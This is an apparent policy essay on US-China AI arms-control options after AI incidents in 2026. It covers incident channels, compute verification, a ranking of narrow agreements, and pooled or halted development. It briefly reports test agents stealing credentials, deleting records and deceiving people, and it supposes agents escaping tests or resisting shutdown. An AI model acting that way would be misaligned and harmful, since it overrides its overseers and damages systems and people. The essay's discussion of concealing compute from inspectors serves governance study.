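OpenAI's disclosure cannot have prompted the AI dialogue between the US and China. Trump and Xi agreed to it in May, two months earlier, and officials were already discussing an emergency channel. On 22 July, the day after the disclosure, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead AI talks in September. Officials had almost certainly been planning them before they knew about the OpenAI incident. In the spring, what Mythos could do had alarmed both governments, not any known incident. Two of Anthropic's incidents had already happened by then, but like the danger aboard the submarine B-59 in 1962, they could not influence anyone who did not know about them.

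The incidents may still have affected what the talks produced. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September meeting that the Americans meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. Earlier that month, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University cited the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI to argue for talks, and found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

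Expectations had also been low. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had told Reuters in July that the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable at the time). The alert system went beyond that, although the governments had been considering one since May. The incidents probably made the channel more urgent and easier to justify at home, but the two governments would likely have agreed on something similar without them. The missile crisis had a stronger effect, because the Soviet Union had refused a separate hotline before October 1962 and accepted one afterwards. There is no sign that Washington or Beijing had rejected an incident channel before July 2026.

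The agreement came about nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while the hotline memorandum came nearly eight months after the missile crisis. Comparing only their speed makes the 2026 agreement look better than it was, because the memorandum specified the cable's route, the equipment and who would pay. Trump and Xi announced only that there would be a channel.

### Is 2026 like 1962?

Berkowitz reported that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The comparison works well for the remedy, because both agreements improve communication between rivals, require very little of them and leave them free to compete. Bessent similarly described the new dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

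The comparison works less well for the events. In October 1962 two governments had nuclear forces on alert against each other, and one submarine captain's mistake could have killed thousands of people within minutes. In the summer of 2026 the agents stole data and credentials, deleted some records and tried to deceive a few people, and the disclosures led to no confrontation between governments. Anyone who accepts Sundararajan's view that testers gave the agents a task and left holes in the test has good reason to reject the comparison, because a company can close such holes without a rival's consent, whereas neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have removed the danger of war on his own.

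On B-59 and in the AI tests, the people in charge had not ordered the dangerous action and could not stop it at once. If an AI agent in an American test broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see what looked like an American cyberattack, and Washington might not yet know that anything had happened. None of the disclosed incidents came near this, but a channel between the two governments could help clear up such a misunderstanding.

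The leaders' reactions also differ. Kennedy and Khrushchev believed they had come close to war, and both wrote afterwards that they wanted to go on to wider agreements. In September 2026 Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead in AI. Neither he nor Xi has called the summer's incidents a near-catastrophe, and on the evidence so far they were not one.

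## Which narrow AI agreements would a worse near-miss be likely to produce?

If an AI agent escaped from a test in the United States or China and came within minutes of shutting down part of the other country's power grid, the two governments would most likely build on what they have already begun. They would compare how they test AI models, repeat more firmly that humans must control major military decisions, and require each other to report incidents. None of these steps needs inspectors. Agreements that slowed or limited AI development would reduce the danger more, but they are much less likely.

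### Reporting and testing

The incident channel lets each government warn the other, but neither has said that it must. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. A duty to report would require each government to make its AI companies disclose incidents to it quickly. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed such an agreement two years before the channel existed, modelled on the Soviet-American accidents agreement of 1971. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that nobody ordered the drone's actions.

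Neither government could easily detect an incident that the other concealed, unless an employee talked. The 1971 agreement had much the same weakness, so this need not prevent a deal, but the wording would matter. A duty to report only incidents that caused serious damage would have missed most of the break-ins of 2026. A duty to report every case in which an agent entered an outside computer without permission would leave officials less room to decide that an incident was too minor to mention.

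Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expect to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. In a Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommend going no further for now. They want experts to share methods for finding a few dangers, such as models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Each government would then act as it saw fit, without trading concessions. The closest nuclear precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts. Daley recounts that the group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the comprehensive test ban's verification system.

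Sharing testing methods needs no inspections, but some of the methods are secret. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, has tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society. Even a list of questions that a model must not answer could help someone build a bomb. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and companies may give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. Asia Society worries more that neither country has one agency with both the expertise to test models and the authority to act on the results.

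### Promises about military AI

The leaders' statements on human control, which covered nuclear weapons in 2024 and major military operations in 2026, depend on each government keeping its word, like the 1971 promise to guard against unauthorised launches. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines anyway. If so, governments give up almost nothing by making the nuclear promise, and it changes little.

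The greater danger comes earlier, when AI systems filter and interpret sensor data for commanders. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted what his computers showed him. An officer with less time and a more persuasive system might not, yet that officer's involvement would still satisfy the promise to keep a human in control. The two governments could promise such officers a minimum time to decide, or access to the raw data, but a foreign inspector could check that only from inside a command post.

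A promise not to use AI against nuclear command systems or critical infrastructure, such as power grids, would require more restraint. In the nearest proposal, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that the two governments define "red lines" around AI-enabled cyber operations, among other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of talks can achieve. Neither government has taken up a published draft.

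The closest model is the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, under which they exchange lists of those facilities every year. Satellites can find a reactor anyway, but a list of the computers that control American missiles would help an attacker, so Washington and Beijing would have to name kinds of systems instead. They could also adapt a clause from earlier arms control treaties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that treaties from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's means of monitoring.

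A promise not to use AI to sabotage infrastructure would be very difficult to check. An intruder who enters a power company's network to spy leaves much the same traces as one preparing to sabotage it, and the victim may never learn whether the intruder used AI. A promise not to sabotage infrastructure by any means would be easier to check than one covering only AI. Asia Society says recent Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure have made the subject especially sensitive.

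Rules for encounters between autonomous military systems (drones and other machines that act without direct human control) would be easier to agree on. According to Ruhl, the US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, suggested an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea accord. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked out the idea in more detail. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, has praised the 1972 accord as a model for managing the rivalry.

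Each side could use its own sensors to check compliance with such rules, because it would be present at every encounter. The rules might require a machine to signal that nobody is aboard, keep a minimum distance and withdraw if it loses contact with its operators. Their wording could be adapted from the existing US-China rules for ships and aircraft. The main obstacle is that Beijing denies those existing rules apply in waters it claims, where drones are most likely to meet.

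### Declaring large training runs

Ruhl also proposed advance notice of major training runs, the long computations in which AI models learn from data, similar to the missile-launch notices of 1988. When he wrote, an order by President Biden required American companies to tell the US government about the largest runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The announcements of September and November 2026 included no such notices between the two countries.

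In a stricter version that Daley works through, any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered types of chip would be illegal unless its owner declared it in advance and accepted monitoring. Both countries could keep building larger models, because the rule would only prevent surprise. National laws would make companies and data centres keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found discrepancies.

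Inspectors could observe a good deal about a data centre. It is a large building that draws a lot of power, and inside it they could check how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes equipment at the edge of the data centre that records the time and a short code, called a hash, for all the data that goes in or out. The code changes if the data changes, so if inspectors later have doubts, the company must show that the work it declared matches the recorded codes. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results.

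Those methods apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well outsiders could find the rest. They measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Four of the eight proposals they studied for controlling AI internationally limit the size of a single training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would need to reach three of those levels if each H100 ran continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

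| Hidden site | How easy it is to find | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Satellites can usually spot the cooling plant | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

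A site small enough to hide easily would need decades to exceed a threshold of 10²⁷, while a container full of chips could exceed 10²⁴ in a few months. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip limit for satellites rests on a single analysis, and that a government working hard at concealment might hide larger sites. They estimate that researchers cannot trace the owners of roughly a million of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips.

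New chips are easier to find than those already sold, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. An agreement could therefore track new chips from the factory, but inspectors would still have to find the ones already sold.

Monitoring would also expose secrets. Daley writes that a rival might learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which data centres do military work and how a leading company organises its research. Even brief reports that a company was complying could reveal the timing of its experiments if they were frequent enough. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Each side would therefore want to disclose less, which would increase the other's doubts about cheating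 and lead it to demand more. The inspection trade-off that defeated earlier arms control proposals would get worse as the tools improved.

The rule could have gaps even if every monitor worked. A company could split a training run among partners or countries so that each part stayed below the threshold. Better training methods could produce the same ability with less computation. If they cut a model's requirement from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁶, a hidden site of 10,000 H100s could train it in about four months without reaching the threshold. Some new abilities come from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which involves no new training run. Lowering the threshold to keep up would interfere with many harmless academic and business projects, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

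If inspectors discovered an undeclared training run only after it ended, the company might already have copied the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training and penalties that grow with the offence, such as closer inspection or a loss of market access.

The think tank NIPP (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons do not fit a competition over chips, energy and skilled people. This is a good objection to treating AI models like warheads, but it is weaker against Daley's rule, which sets no cap and monitors one of the inputs that NIPP considers decisive. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and release the most advanced models.

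A bigger problem for Daley's rule is that a country may have no incentive to join. The rule assumes that neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent. As Daley acknowledges, a government that thought it was about to win decisively would be worse off if it announced its next step.

A complete halt to training might be easier to check than his rule. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares two ways to check AI training. Confirming that known chips run only approved models would support a pause on all training. Confirming that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it lets some training continue. In 1963, governments could check a partial test ban without inspectors, but not a total one. For AI training on known chips, a total ban may be easier to check, but both countries would have to give up much more. Neither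 kind of check would find hidden chips.

### Limits on release and on self-improvement

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them once they are published. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that companies' decisions about releasing advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. An agreement to keep the weights of the most capable models private would have a similar purpose to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A public release, like a nuclear test in the atmosphere, is easy to see, although a secret transfer or theft would not be.

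A ban on releasing the strongest models' weights would be hard to agree on because it would fall mostly on China. Nearly all of China's leading models are open, and it has used them to spread its technology at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. Washington also endorsed open models in its AI plan of July 2025. But in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to the company's two strongest models, and a month later it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A ban would therefore have little effect on American companies.

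A ban on AI that improves AI without human direction would be a partial limit, like the 1963 treaty. Asia Society expects the two governments to discuss self-improvement only in the most optimistic case. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement that would restrict such research, among many other things.

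The ban would first have to define what it prohibits. Companies already use AI for much of their programming and research, and a manager who glances at a weekly summary might count as human direction. Inspectors would then need access to the companies' most valuable work. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including resident auditors, like the government inspectors who have worked full-time at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only violations to inspectors. He also suggests sudden inspections like those allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no member has ever demanded one.

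### What would be AI's underground testing?

Small-scale research into better training methods is the strongest candidate for an AI counterpart to underground testing. Scher cites a study finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Under a rule about large training runs, the United States and China could openly continue this research, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing weapons underground after 1963.

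Small AI experiments are limited in a way that underground nuclear tests were not, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail at full scale. A team that wanted to know whether its method would improve a frontier model would eventually need a larger, more visible run.

Small-scale research is also a worse loophole than underground testing in another respect. Underground testing improved the weapons without bringing fallout back, so the treaty kept its main benefit. Small-scale research can lead to better training methods, which lower the computation a dangerous model requires, so a rule based on computation would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to catch. Seismographs also got better at detecting underground tests over the years, whereas each gain in efficiency makes AI experiments easier to hide.

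People may be easier to watch than chips. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, and suggests paying those who report secret projects, as the US financial regulator pays its informants. If each person on a secret project had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 50 staff would have about a 64 per cent chance of exposure that year. A project with five people and many AI agents would have only about a 10 per cent chance. Automating the research would therefore weaken this way of catching secret projects, unless inspectors could monitor the agents.

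### Which agreements are most likely?

The ranking below is a judgement about which agreements Washington and Beijing would accept within a few years of a worse near-miss. It gives most weight to cost and the need for inspection, and does not measure how much good each agreement would do.

| Rank | Agreement | Cost | Inspection needed | Secrets exposed | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty to report serious incidents | Low | None | Companies' failures | Channel exists; 1971 text to adapt |
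| 2 | Firmer promise of human control | Very low | None practical | None | Statements of 2024 and 2026 |
| 3 | Shared testing methods | Low | None | Some tests | On the agenda |
| 4 | Rules for encounters between autonomous systems | Low | None | Few | 1972 and 2014 texts to adapt |
| 5 | Notice of large training runs, without monitoring | Low to moderate | None | Timing of companies' work | 1988 text to adapt |
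| 6 | No AI attacks on nuclear command or infrastructure | Moderate | None practical | Few, if they exchange no lists | None |
| 7 | Daley's rule on declared and monitored runs | Moderate | Extensive | Many | Outline only |
| 8 | Limits on releasing weights | High for China | None for public releases | None | None |
| 9 | Ban on unsupervised self-improvement | High | Very intrusive | Many | Researchers' text |

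The kind of near-miss could affect this order more than anything else. A collision between drones would favour rules for encounters, and an attack on a power grid would favour a promise not to attack infrastructure. If criminals used an open Chinese model to cause a disaster inside China, Beijing might decide that limits on releasing weights were in its own interest. An AI system that improved itself and then resisted its developers' attempts to stop it would do the most to make a ban on self-improvement possible, but the ban would be no easier to check.

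Daley's rule would become more likely if engineers could confirm that a company was complying without revealing much else, as the X-ray scanner did at the Soviet missile plant. So far researchers have shown this only for six narrow tasks, and not against a determined government. The rule would become less likely if either government came to believe that a short lead would decide the race. A collapse of the trade truce could delay everything in the table.

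Public opinion may matter less than it seems. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That could help a president win support for an agreement, but Beijing would still have to accept checks on compliance.

Preparation is easier to control. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, but they still urge experts to do the technical work before an opportunity comes. Daley proposes short rounds of tests in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies find out what each method detects and what information it gives away. Each country could begin these tests on its own, without waiting for an agreement. If both governments had the results when the next near-miss came, they could consider Daley's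 rule while they were still alarmed.

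## Could an AI near-miss lead to pooled development instead?

All nine agreements in the ranking would leave the United States and China building frontier AI separately. Pooled AI development would replace their rival projects with one that several countries own together. A frightening enough incident might lead the United States to set up such a project with its allies. A joint project with China is much less likely, although some features of AI make sharing more attractive than it was for nuclear weapons.

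### Plans for a shared project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one of the strictest versions of pooled development. A single laboratory, supported by many governments, would be the only place allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computation, for which they suggested 10²⁴ operations. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs and track the sale of AI chips. The laboratory would sit in a neutral country such as Singapore, cut off from the internet. Its researchers would first try to match existing models with safer designs, and build stronger ones only if they succeeded. The hardest part would be getting governments to accept the ban on everyone else, which Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss.

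Other plans copy CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a "CERN for AI" could lend computing power to researchers, study how to control AI, work on problems such as clean energy, or train frontier models. Governments can agree on the first fairly easily. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to widen scientists' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Only a laboratory that trained frontier models would pool what the rivals are competing over, and CERN is a limited model for that because it never had to stop anyone else from building an accelerator.

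Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how it worked. In August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, Congress created a private company called COMSAT to build the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own it. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes.

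The United States pooled communications satellites, a strategic technology, with friendly countries in the same years that it settled for a hotline and a partial test ban with Moscow. No near-miss prompted this. Washington wanted to win over developing countries and keep the telephone company AT&T from monopolising the network. It also needed other governments' consent, because the satellites were of little use without ground stations abroad. The US armed forces kept separate systems, and the Soviet Union set up a small rival network in 1971.

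Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. Eight other founders would hold 15 per cent between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10 per cent, and the project would sell the other 23 per cent. Companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would build the models under contract.

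The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give an AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Forethought would encourage China to buy shares but not make it a founder, because it assumes Washington would not accept China as one. Blocking a major decision would take more than a third of the votes, so China could not do it alone even if it bought every share on sale. The Soviet Union rejected a similar position in 1946, when Baruch proposed to remove its veto over punishments.

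### Stopping together

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a shared project would be too dangerous, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI much smarter than humans act as people intend. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that everyone stop working towards such an AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its governing council. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an earlier draft with a similar aim, borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

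The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Existing models could stay in use.

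The agreement would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The research ban is therefore essential to the plan, but it would be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

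| Plan | Owner | Builder | Enforcement | Who could block decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states together | One laboratory | Members check each other's bans on large runs | Member states collectively |
| CERN for frontier AI | Member states together | Shared laboratory | None, unless members also ban rival projects | A majority, if it copied CERN's voting |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States 52%, others 48% | Companies under contract | Loss of AI-related trade for countries that keep training | The United States; any four founders on major decisions |
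| Halt agreement | No joint owner | Nobody above the limit | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, sanctions | The United States and China |

Some proposals would set up joint oversight without joint ownership. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led global AI body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). People often compare such bodies to the International Atomic Energy Agency, although most of the studies reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also stress the differences between AI and nuclear technology.

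### Why AI might be different

Governments have taken radical plans seriously before. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the attempts to put the atomic bomb under international control between 1944 and 1951. It finds that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is extremely disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. The supporters of such a proposal need not be idealists. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, had taken a hard line on the bomb, but he adopted a plan for international control once he found that the American monopoly was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow.

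An AI near-miss could create similar conditions, and it might also make both rivals afraid of the same thing. In 1962 each government saw the other as the main danger and its own weapons as protection. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could threaten both countries, and neither could deter it by building a stronger one. Some Chinese experts share this worry. MIRI's collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a warning that AI could in the long term replace humans and cause their extinction. However, MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, and an expert's warning does not commit Beijing to anything.

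Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more of them add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. A government that fell slightly behind might therefore fear never catching up, which would give it a strong reason to ask for a share. But the prospect of a lasting lead also gives the leader a reason to refuse.

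An invented example shows how fear of losing control could change the leader's mind. Suppose controlling advanced AI is worth 100 points, and losing the race or losing control of the AI is worth nothing. The leader thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The laggard, also optimistic, puts its own chance at 40 per cent. Both believe a joint project would carry a 2 per cent risk of losing control, so they would expect to have 98 points to divide.

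| Risk of losing control in a race | Leader expects from racing | Laggard expects from racing | Total | Can 98 points satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 36 | 108 | No |
| 20% | 64 | 32 | 96 | Barely |
| 40% | 48 | 24 | 72 | Easily |

In general, if *p* and *q* are the two sides' estimates of their own chances, *r* is the risk in a race and *c* the risk in a joint project, both can gain from pooling when

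(1 − *r*)(*p* + *q*) < 1 − *c*

With these numbers, that means a risk above about 18 per cent. A near-miss could push both governments past that point even if neither became less confident of winning. But the example assumes that they trust the joint project to be safer, trust each other to honour the division, and are both alarmed by the incident. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory, officials in Washington might conclude only that Chinese laboratories were careless.

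A deal would be easier to enforce because few companies make advanced chips, but the most important of them are in places friendly to the United States. That makes it easier for Washington to pool AI with its allies and shut China out than to share with China. An allied pool, like the allied missile fleet proposed in the 1960s, would leave the main rivals competing with each other.

Governments also have no settled idea of how to keep the peace between AI powers, so entrenched theories would be less of an obstacle to pooling after an AI near-miss than they were after the missile crisis. But pooling failed in 1946, before strategists had developed their theory of nuclear deterrence.

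### Why the leader would probably refuse

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Argentina and Brazil are a partial exception, but neither was a great power. Kissinger and Allison argued that calls to pause AI or put it under a world body would fail because either step would require leading states to surrender some sovereignty. Bessent similarly said on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank.

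The leading country also has to judge what it would give up first. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the Baruch Plan, because the United States could have walked away partway through having lost little. A joint AI project would face the same problem, though it is less clear which side could leave so easily. If American companies handed over their best models on the first day, China could leave with what it had learned. If they waited until China had stopped its own projects, China would have to trust them to hand over the models afterward.

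This problem is worse for AI than for uranium because software is easy to copy. The planners of 1946 counted on about a year's warning after a government seized an atomic plant, but a government that seized a finished AI model could use it the same day. Forethought suggests encrypting the models and dividing them among the nine founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These safeguards might work among allies, but engineers would have to show that they could withstand the intelligence services of the project's own members.

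Governments do not own the leading American models either. In 1946 the United States could offer to hand over its bombs and plants because it had paid for them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Britain gave its AI Security Institute £100 million for its first two years. The US government could buy the companies' cooperation with contracts, as Forethought proposes, or compel it by law, but investors would resist losing expected profits. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* offers them an easier alternative, in which private companies keep building AI and people around the world buy shares in them. That would spread the profits, but owning shares would not by itself let a foreign government stop a training run it thought dangerous.

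To build an AI together, Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on what it was for, including how it should answer questions about Taiwan, whether it could help censors or police, and which military uses to permit. They could postpone some of these choices if they only agreed to stop building. Wilkinson and colleagues also think that China could not now accept outside access to its models and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty.

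A near-miss might not settle any of this, because companies and governments can hide it or explain it away. Critics could already blame badly built tests for the break-ins of 2026. Only an incident that did serious harm in both countries, and that experts from both could trace to the same cause, would be hard to explain away.

For these reasons, a joint project among American allies seems possible after a severe crisis. One that included China would probably also require a change of government or outlook in the United States, China or both. The two countries would find a temporary halt somewhat easier to accept than joint ownership, since neither would have to give its models to the other, but a halt would still require more intrusive inspection than any they have agreed to.

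### Having a plan ready

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that a crisis may briefly make agreement possible and that governments should prepare draft treaties now. Each draft would settle the main obligations and be divided into modules, so that negotiators could choose the ones that fit the crisis. The United States had a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases.

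Wilkinson and colleagues' three main cases show that the size of a crisis does not decide the outcome. The 2008 financial crisis hurt all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to respond. The crisis led to stricter international rules for banks. WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 200,000 computers in one day in 2017, led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks but produced little international action. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that agreement is most likely when the cause is clear, all major powers suffer, people trust the experts and an institution already exists to coordinate the response. Three cases are too few to establish this rule, but Chernobyl fits it fairly well.

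In the nuclear record, having a draft ready helped the modest agreements of 1963 but not the earlier plans to pool development. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was ready seven months after Hiroshima. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find, the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. A better draft would not have removed the mistrust, and they think the talks would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough.

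Modular drafts also carry a risk for anyone who wants pooling, because governments offered a set of AI modules would probably choose the least demanding one, as the Soviet Union did when it accepted the hotline on its own. Intelsat's founders kept their first agreement from becoming the last by requiring the United States, in the interim agreements of 1964, to call a conference on permanent terms. Those terms took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's control of the management, according to Forethought. The allies secured a date for revision before they knew how strong their position would be.

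Preparation should also cover routine legal and administrative questions. A joint AI laboratory would raise the same disputes over tax and liability that held up the shared warning centre in Moscow. It would also raise the question of whose courts would try an employee who stole a model. Lawyers and engineers can work on these problems without any government committing to pooled development, so the work is worth doing even if it is unlikely to be used.

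### Would pooling be safer?

A pooled project would end the race between its members, which should give them more time to test each model. It could also concentrate power dangerously. A body with a legal monopoly on the strongest AI would have no competitor to expose its mistakes or offer people an alternative. Under the Intelsat plan, a single government could make most of the decisions. Forethought recognises the danger but still prefers a coalition to a purely American project, because the other founders would demand checks on American power. That is a fair argument against an American monopoly, but a weaker one against leaving development to several well-regulated companies.

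A shared project would also be a single point of failure. A thief who broke in could take every member's work at once, and a flaw in one model could affect every country that used it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership. This would give researchers a better chance of catching each other's errors, but it would also give thieves more places to attack.

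Pooling could speed up the technology it was meant to control. Forethought proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. The plan works only if the project's leaders then choose to slow down. A halt would not depend on that choice, but it would give governments new powers to track researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful AI.

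Governments could halt AI development first and pool it later. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. Governments that stopped first would have time to negotiate who could shut the project down, instead of deciding in the weeks after a disaster.
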